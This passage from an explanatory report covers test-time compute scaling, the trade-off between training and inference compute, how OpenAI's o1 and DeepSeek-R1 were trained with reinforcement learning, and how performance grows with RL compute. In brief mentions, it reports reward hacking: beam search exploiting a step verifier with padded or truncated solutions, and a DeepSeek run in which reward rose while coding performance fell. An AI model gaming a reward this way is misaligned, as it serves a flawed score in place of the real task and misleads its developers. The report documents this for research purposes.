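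One experiment compared best-of-n with beam search, using a verifier that scored each step of a solution. Beam search was clearly better with few attempts, but with many it often did worse than best-of-n because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or cut down to one or two. More beam search lowered accuracy on the two easiest groups of problems but consistently helped on the next two. No method made much difference on the hardest group. A more thorough search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring each step, generally did worst for the amount of compute it used.

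In another experiment, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model to revise its own earlier answers. Spending the whole compute budget on a single chain of revisions worked best for easy problems, while several separate chains worked best for harder ones, presumably because the first approach was more often wrong. Revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones, so they still needed a vote or a verifier to choose the best answer in each chain.

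Choosing the best method for each difficulty group matched or nearly matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 attempts instead of 64. This does not count the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty, so achieving the saving in practice would require a way to recognise hard questions with much less compute.

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. A model M times larger takes M times the compute to pretrain and M times the compute for each answer. A developer who trains the small model can spend the difference on extra attempts. Since each pretraining token takes three times as much compute as a generated one, the small model can use this many times its normal inference compute for the same total:

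M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number it was pretrained on. For M = 14, the small model gets about 258 attempts per question if R is 0.16, 63 if R is 0.79, and 16 if R is 22. The more people use a model, the less compute is available for each question.

The small model generally won on easy and medium questions, and on some harder ones when R was low. The large model usually won on the hardest questions or when R was high. Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and pretraining compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'". A possible reason, based on the formula for pass@k, is that extra attempts add little on the hardest problems because p is close to zero, whereas a larger model may have a higher p.

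The comparison favoured the small model in two ways. The large model answered each question only once, although it could have used a few extra attempts too. It also had more parameters but no more training data, which isn't the most efficient use of pretraining compute.

Later work found that search can overcome even larger gaps in model size, but that no strategy is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with search beat a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, and that the best strategy depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on four reasoning datasets and also found that no strategy was best across all of them.

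### How much test-time compute replaces training compute

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) estimated the exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, guided by the network. Examining more positions takes more test-time compute and produces better play.

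During training, the search always covered 64 positions. Jones then tested the networks on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions and found many combinations of training and search that played equally well. Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold reduction in test-time compute, until the search covered only one position.

Jones had expected search to need much less test-time compute than this, since it has to find only one good move, while training has to improve play in every position. But the improvement from training also applies to every later move, which explains why training compute helps so much.

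Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. A simple model gives the same result. Each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Jones cautioned that the match might be a coincidence, but if it isn't, playing Hex well may be a lot like best-of-n sampling.

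In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared the trade-off between training and inference compute across several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates in orders of magnitude, and the table converts these into factors.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Opposite change in test-time compute |
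|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 40 times | 40 times |
| Repeated sampling with costly checking | 10 times | 28 times |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The last two rows show that how much training compute repeated sampling can replace depends on how easily answers can be checked. When checking is hard, sampling can replace at most a tenfold increase in training compute. When checking is easy, it can replace a thousandfold increase, but each factor of 10 in training takes about a factor of 100 in sampling. Easier checking raises the limit on this exchange but doesn't make each attempt more useful.

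Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a typical technique saves a factor of about 10 in either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than a factor of 10 in the other. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this on recent models, including reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. The ratio in FLOP may be lower still, because models with less training compute are often smaller and use less compute per token. Scores also levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period, so extra inference compute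 can make up for less training compute only up to a point.

Most of these estimates fall between 10 and 30, which is encouraging because they come from a board game, older language models and current ones. Only the estimate for checking that takes little compute, at around 100, is far outside that range. All are averages, though, and the results by difficulty suggest that the rate is much worse on problems a model can barely solve.

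### Pretraining a model that will make many attempts

If developers can exchange one kind of compute for the other, the best model to pretrain depends on how people will use it. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the attempts to the formula:

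L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and k is the number of attempts. L is now the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a task, rather than the loss on ordinary text. It reaches zero when the model is certain to solve every problem within k attempts. Training takes 6ND FLOP and the k attempts take 2Nk FLOP per token position, each with a fixed limit. Halving N therefore allows twice as many attempts. This raises A/N^a but lowers G/k^g, so the best model is smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the training compute saved is used to train on more data.

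Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, and fitted a second formula that predicts pass@k directly. Both formulas predict that the best model is far smaller, and trained on far more data, than the Chinchilla rule implies. To check this, the researchers trained 21 small models for much longer than usual. With equal training and inference budgets, the best of these beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks.

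On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model scored 27.3%. Judging by the training budget, the small model saw about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the large one about 21. The advantage of smaller, overtrained models remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks that allowed it, although the best models were then somewhat less overtrained. This fits earlier evidence that heavily overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

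The LAMBADA result is less impressive than it looks because the inference budget gave the small model about 27 guesses and the large one about two, and a problem counted as solved if any guess was right. In real use, something would have to pick the right word out of the 27. The analysis in effect assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute, and the work on imperfect verifiers suggests that weaker models lose more when the verifier makes mistakes. All the models were tiny, and on several tasks even the best ones scored below 2%. The direction of the result is probably right for tasks where checks are reliable and take little compute, such as formal proofs, but the recommended model sizes may not carry over to large models.

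Even so, the result weakens the link between pretraining loss and what a model can do with a given amount of inference compute. The corrected pretraining formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute, it gives about 2.01, slightly worse than Gopher's loss. But the smaller model could make seven attempts with the compute Chinchilla uses for one. If Chinchilla solved a problem 30% of the time, the smaller model would need a success rate of only 5% per attempt to match it, provided a checker could pick out the correct answer. A forecast based on loss would rank the smaller model lower, even on tasks where it did better with the same inference compute.

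A scaling law that leaves out deployment therefore predicts roughly what a model can do in one attempt. Its forecasts will be most accurate for tasks whose answers are hard to check and for problems the model almost never solves. They will be too low by the most where answers are easy to check and the model occasionally succeeds. The law may also mispredict which models developers will build, since a laboratory that plans for many attempts per problem has a reason to overtrain its models even more.

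## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: learning to reason by reinforcement learning

Repeated sampling wastes effort because each attempt starts over without using the earlier ones. A reasoning model instead writes one long chain of thought, in which it can check steps, find mistakes and try other approaches before it answers. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check.

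OpenAI released the first public reasoning model, an early version of o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74.4% of the problems on the 2024 AIME in a single attempt, while GPT-4o, its non-reasoning predecessor, solved 9.3%. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 50.6% to 77.3%. The gain on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, was under three points. The older methods raised o1's AIME score further, to 83.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts and to 93% when a trained scorer chose among 1,000.

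OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, but it did not publish the training method or the amounts of compute, and it hid the model's chain of thought from users. Most of what is publicly known about how to make such a model comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025.

### The training loop

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, but gave it no advice on how to reason.

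At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Software then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran each program on a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the model earned a separate reward for formatting its response properly. The DeepSeek team left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check.

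The next step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer is than the others in its group. If r_i is the reward for answer i in a group of G answers, its advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. Ignoring the layout reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong answers somewhat less likely.

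A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, but if 15 are correct, each has an advantage of only about 0.26. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a correct answer, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

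The full objective also limits how far the model can move in one update. For each answer, training tries to increase:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

In this formula, ρ_i is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, the objective stops increasing once a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

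This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The more common method at the time, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That takes a lot of memory and compute, and the reward is hard to predict when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, so it doesn't need the second network.

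Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, including the tokens of a wrong step that the model went on to correct. Training therefore makes noticing and fixing mistakes more likely whenever it leads to a correct answer, even though nobody has labelled any step as good or bad. The team also tried scoring individual steps and training with tree search, but gave up on both because steps were too difficult to judge reliably and there were too many possible continuations to search.

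### What happened to R1-Zero during training

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. The largest gains were on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

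The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The team did not reward length, but longer reasoning was more often correct, so training reinforced it. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both answer length and the score jumped. Some of the improvement on the training curve therefore came from a larger token budget.

The content of the reasoning changed too. Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

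R1-Zero may not have developed all of this by itself. Its pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have contained similar reasoning. To test whether the method depended on such data, the team used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This is good evidence that the method works without examples from an earlier reasoning model. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or makes existing ones more reliable, but other experiments have tested that directly.

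### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was poor at writing and general questions. To make R1, the team started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, and ran a first round of reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them. A second round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with scores from models trained on preferences between answers.

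The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. All three have the same base model, so a forecast based on pretraining compute or loss would be the same for all three.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
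| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the AIME score but barely helped R1-Zero fix real software bugs, and R1-Zero was far worse than the chat model at following instructions. The later training stages fixed the instruction following but lowered the science score by a few points. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so the comparison probably understates what reasoning training adds.

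The gains extended to subjects with little connection to the training problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 scored 66.7% in law, compared with 55.1% for V3. R1 also had extra fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain.

### What the training cost

Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips running for a little over eight days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $202,000. The remaining stages of R1 took 46,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the experiments that led up to the final runs.

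Wolfe's figure for R1-Zero, 3.75% of pretraining compute, is consistent with these GPU-hours if pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. The share of FLOP was probably smaller. The model wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in all. Generating and training on them would have taken roughly 2% of the FLOP used in pretraining even if every answer had reached the maximum length, and most were much shorter. The share of GPU-hours is higher because chips are less efficient at generating text one token at a time than at processing existing text.

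DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion, produced no meaningful gain on the AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no larger, suggests that what a model learned in pretraining matters as well as its size.

Small models can also gain from a larger model's training through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples collected for R1. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score. A forecast based on a small model's own training compute would miss these gains, since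 most of the computation went into training another model.

### Better reasoning or longer reasoning?

Reasoning training could raise a score by making a model more accurate with the same number of tokens, or by enabling it to make good use of many more. The distinction matters because longer reasoning makes every task more expensive.

Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), measured how much the first reasoning models gained from reasoning better at a fixed length and how much from reasoning longer. He plotted a reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and drew a trend line. The first gain is the vertical distance from the earlier, non-reasoning model up to this line, and the second is the rise along the line. On the hardest level of MATH, the score rose by 34 percentage points, of which 6 came from better reasoning at the same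 length and 28 from reasoning up to 30 times as long.

That attributes 82% of the gain to longer reasoning. Ord gives shares of 63% for GPQA Diamond and 92% for another benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, better reasoning at a fixed length added 9 points, and longer reasoning therefore added about 15. The two kinds of gain also have very different costs. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that reasoning training added only about 1% to the total training cost of the models these were built on, while getting their full performance cost 30 times as much per task.

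A non-reasoning model probably couldn't have had most of the gain just by using more tokens, even though 82% of it is attributed to longer reasoning. In the supplement by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 24.7% of 366 competition problems from 2024 with an average of 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793. A majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than R1 and hardly improved its score. On the AIME, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting is not the best possible use of extra tokens, but the gap is so large that both the training and the extra tokens seem to be necessary. Ord similarly describes the training as unlocking the use of longer reasoning.

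R1 also reasoned for longer on harder problems, using under 7,000 tokens on the easier competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. It adjusted the length as it worked, without first sampling many answers to measure the difficulty, but it sometimes wrote far too much about simple questions.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. If a model uses a hundred times as many tokens on a project that takes a person a hundred times as long, its cost relative to the person's hasn't changed. This distinction doesn't undermine Ord's result for mathematics tests, because the problems stayed the same while the answers grew longer. It matters more for later models, which use more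 tokens partly because they do much larger tasks.

### What the upgrade was worth in training compute

Epoch AI based its estimate of a roughly tenfold compute-equivalent gain on an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute. By that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. A similar comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gave gains of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

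These numbers are very uncertain. Few models have both a published score and a known training budget, and Epoch AI had to guess which non-reasoning model each reasoning model came from. The gain also depends on how long the model reasons, so there isn't a single correct figure.

Epoch AI attributed roughly half of Claude's gain to training and half to longer reasoning, which seems to conflict with Ord's estimate. Their methods partly explain the difference. Epoch AI credited training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained with extended reasoning switched off, but even then the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Epoch AI also compared multiples of training compute, whereas Ord compared percentage points. By either estimate, a forecaster who held the token budget fixed would have missed at least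 half of the improvement.

Reasoning training improved scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and only about 10% showed essentially no improvement. The tests where scores barely changed included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. These results probably overstate how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work, because benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check.

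Progress on general measures of capability also sped up around this time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. The change came five months before o1's release, so reasoning models can't explain all of it, but they are a plausible reason the faster pace continued.

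### Long tasks and answers that are hard to check

*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) reported that R1 had a large influence on later research. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but developers have since extended the same training loop to agents. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns, and the reward depends on whether the finished work passes its tests. Microsoft AI trained its coding specialist this way.

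Time is one of the difficulties. R1-Zero's training steps took a little over a minute each on average. If every attempt took an hour to run and check, 10,400 steps done one after another would take more than 14 months. The R1 team said they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation was slow, and suggested letting evaluations run in the background while training continues.

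For essays, advice and other work without a correct answer, developers need a different source of reward. A second model can judge short answers reliably if it has a reference answer. For open-ended writing, Guo and colleagues used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. A model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of the team's runs, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. They therefore used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round.

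OpenAI saw a similar limit with o1. People strongly preferred the early version to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Developers have since tried to train models on answers that are hard to check. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, as an example. Forecasters can use the ease of checking answers as a rough guide to where reinforcement learning will raise performance furthest above what pretraining suggests, though it would not have predicted the gain in law.

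## How performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

DeepSeek used only a few per cent as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as it had for pretraining. Laboratories have since used much more, and forecasters need to know how much each further increase improves performance. Two analyses of this relationship appeared in October 2025. Researchers at Meta and several universities measured it in their own training runs, while Toby Ord estimated it from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

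### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and, every 100 steps, had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

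R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R_0 is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 61%, its midpoint is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. After 2,000 GPU-hours, it scores 40.5%. After 20,000, it has made 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, of its total gain and scores 57.3%, about 17 points higher. Another tenfold increase, to 200,000, adds only about 3 points, bringing the score to 60.6%. The values of B that Khatri and colleagues measured were mostly between 1.6 and 2.5, so their curves flattened even faster.

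Researchers combined the best training choices they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a performance ceiling of 64.5%, and results from the second half followed the curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%, which was clearly wrong. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

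The prediction was easier than it sounds because, by the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added at most 3 percentage points to the model's score. Still, the experiment showed that a plateau can be forecast well before training ends, at least when the training recipe is stable.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

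Khatri and colleagues used the formula mainly to compare training methods. Some methods reach the same ceiling sooner, and others reach a higher one. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other, so smaller differences between methods may be noise.

Replacing GRPO's clipped loss with a newer loss called CISPO raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. The loss is the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. GRPO's clipping removes a token from the update once its probability has changed too much, whereas CISPO keeps the token but limits its weight.

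Numerical precision also affected performance. One set of chips generates the answers and another trains the model, and their software calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, so these small differences distort the update. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer reduced the differences and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

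Other choices, such as how the researchers averaged the loss over tokens and normalised the advantages, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. A scheduling method called PipelineRL sends each updated model immediately to the chips that generate answers, even if they are halfway through one. The chips spend less time idle, so the model approaches its ceiling sooner.

It is hard to separate the components that change the ceiling from those that change only the speed. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, nearly every version reached about the same ceiling. The precision fix made little difference in that test, although it helped again when they trained a larger model. They also list the choice of training problems as affecting only speed, but in an earlier experiment the ceiling rose when they dropped problems the model already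 solved at least 90% of the time. The ceiling seems to depend on the whole recipe rather than on any single component.

Larger training runs changed the ceiling too, as their fitted values show.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Maximum answer length of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
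| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches gave better final results but took more than four times as long to reach the midpoint, so both would have looked like mistakes in a short experiment. The larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the results of this stage depend heavily on the starting model.

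### Ord's comparison with test-time compute

When OpenAI announced o1, it published one chart of AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute and another against test-time compute. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes with the numbers removed. Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold range. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute. The reinforcement learning line was about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

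OpenAI's launch video for o3 had a similar chart, in which four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. This fits the rule if each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. But the tenfold increase for GPT-5 is inferred from the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

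Ord then estimated that reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow by a factor of a million to match one step in the GPT series. OpenAI increased pretraining compute a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, or about a hundredfold per step, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Citing Jones's board-game experiments and Epoch AI, Ord estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute, which is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so it needs six.

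Jones's own ratio gives a smaller number. In Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute was equivalent to about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, so a hundredfold increase was equivalent to about 225-fold (15 × 15). Doubling the number of tenfold increases means squaring this, which gives about 50,000, a twentieth of Ord's figure. With Epoch AI's estimates for other techniques, the same calculation could give anything from 10,000 (for tree search) to 100 million (for repeated sampling when checking answers takes little compute).

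The million-fold estimate is therefore very uncertain, because it combines conversion rates from a board game, older language models and one mathematics competition. But even the corrected figure, 50,000 times the compute of the largest current training runs, would be unaffordable for the foreseeable future, so getting a whole GPT step from more reinforcement learning alone is still impractical.

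### Why the first gains cost so little

Reinforcement learning could scale this badly and still be worth scaling up, because it began as a tiny share of total training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. The table extends Ord's calculation.

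| Reinforcement learning compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. He expected a further tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

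Ord linked the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before a checker marks the answer right or wrong, and that verdict provides at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

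A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ord's essay pointed out a gap in this explanation. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute, its curve on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. The slope is shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, a hundred times the compute allows only about ten times as many steps. R1-Zero's answers did lengthen during training, so this may partly explain the shallower slope.

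### Objections and later models

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI called the data limited. The charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and the only published training curves are for versions of the AIME. Training recipes also improve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, although those runs were far smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI added that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the total cost.

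Another objection is that a model with more reinforcement learning can solve problems that the earlier model can't solve with any amount of test-time compute. If so, the exchange rate between reinforcement-learning compute and test-time compute applies only to problems that both models can solve. Ord replied that most of the benefit still comes through longer reasoning, so the developer pays for the training and also pays more for every task.

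Ord's curve also looks very different from ScaleRL's. With the fitted values for the standard ScaleRL recipe, going from 1,500 to 15,000 GPU-hours produces about 70% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase produces about 3%. OpenAI's scores kept rising through four tenfold increases. The most likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model, problems and recipe fixed, while a company can add harder problems and change its methods as it goes. Those changes could produce a series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, which together can look like one long straight line.

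Models released in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-5, so progress continued even if scaling became more expensive. It is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the leading laboratories rarely publish how much of it they do, and the gains could also have come from better recipes, more pretraining or more test-time compute. Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps. That is evidence against an early plateau, but it is also the pattern Ord described, in which each equal gain takes ten times as much training as the last.

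The arithmetic behind Ord's warning about cost still holds, but his suggestion that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence looks weaker. The number of tokens needed for a given FrontierMath score fell sharply during 2025, so at least some of the improvement did not come from reasoning for longer. Ord has since said that the suggestion came across more strongly than he intended.

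### Straight lines and how far they extend

Fitting a ceiling takes a long run, because the curve has to start flattening before anyone can tell where it will end. Many researchers therefore use a simpler log-linear formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R = R_ref + b log10(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain in score per tenfold increase in compute. The two formulas give almost the same scores near the middle of an S-curve. In the invented example, a line with the curve's slope at 2,000 GPU-hours predicts 47.6% at 4,000 GPU-hours, while the S-curve predicts 47.3%. At 200,000 GPU-hours, the line predicts 88%, which is above the S-curve's ceiling of 61%.

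Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both formulas on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it once on mathematics problems and once on mathematics and coding problems, fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued both runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly, and nothing in those data showed whether a run would level off. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the line increasingly overestimated it.

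Predictions for mathematics tests and for average scores remained accurate up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, the language model picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training gradually makes it more likely to pick strategies that work. Both formulas closely approximate the resulting curve over a limited range of compute, so a good fit within that range is weak evidence about performance beyond it.

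The slope depends on pretraining. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and model size had a weaker effect. Forecasts that treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate sources of progress would miss this. Most of the chess runs were too short to estimate a performance ceiling, and only the models with 20 million parameters gave a usable estimate.

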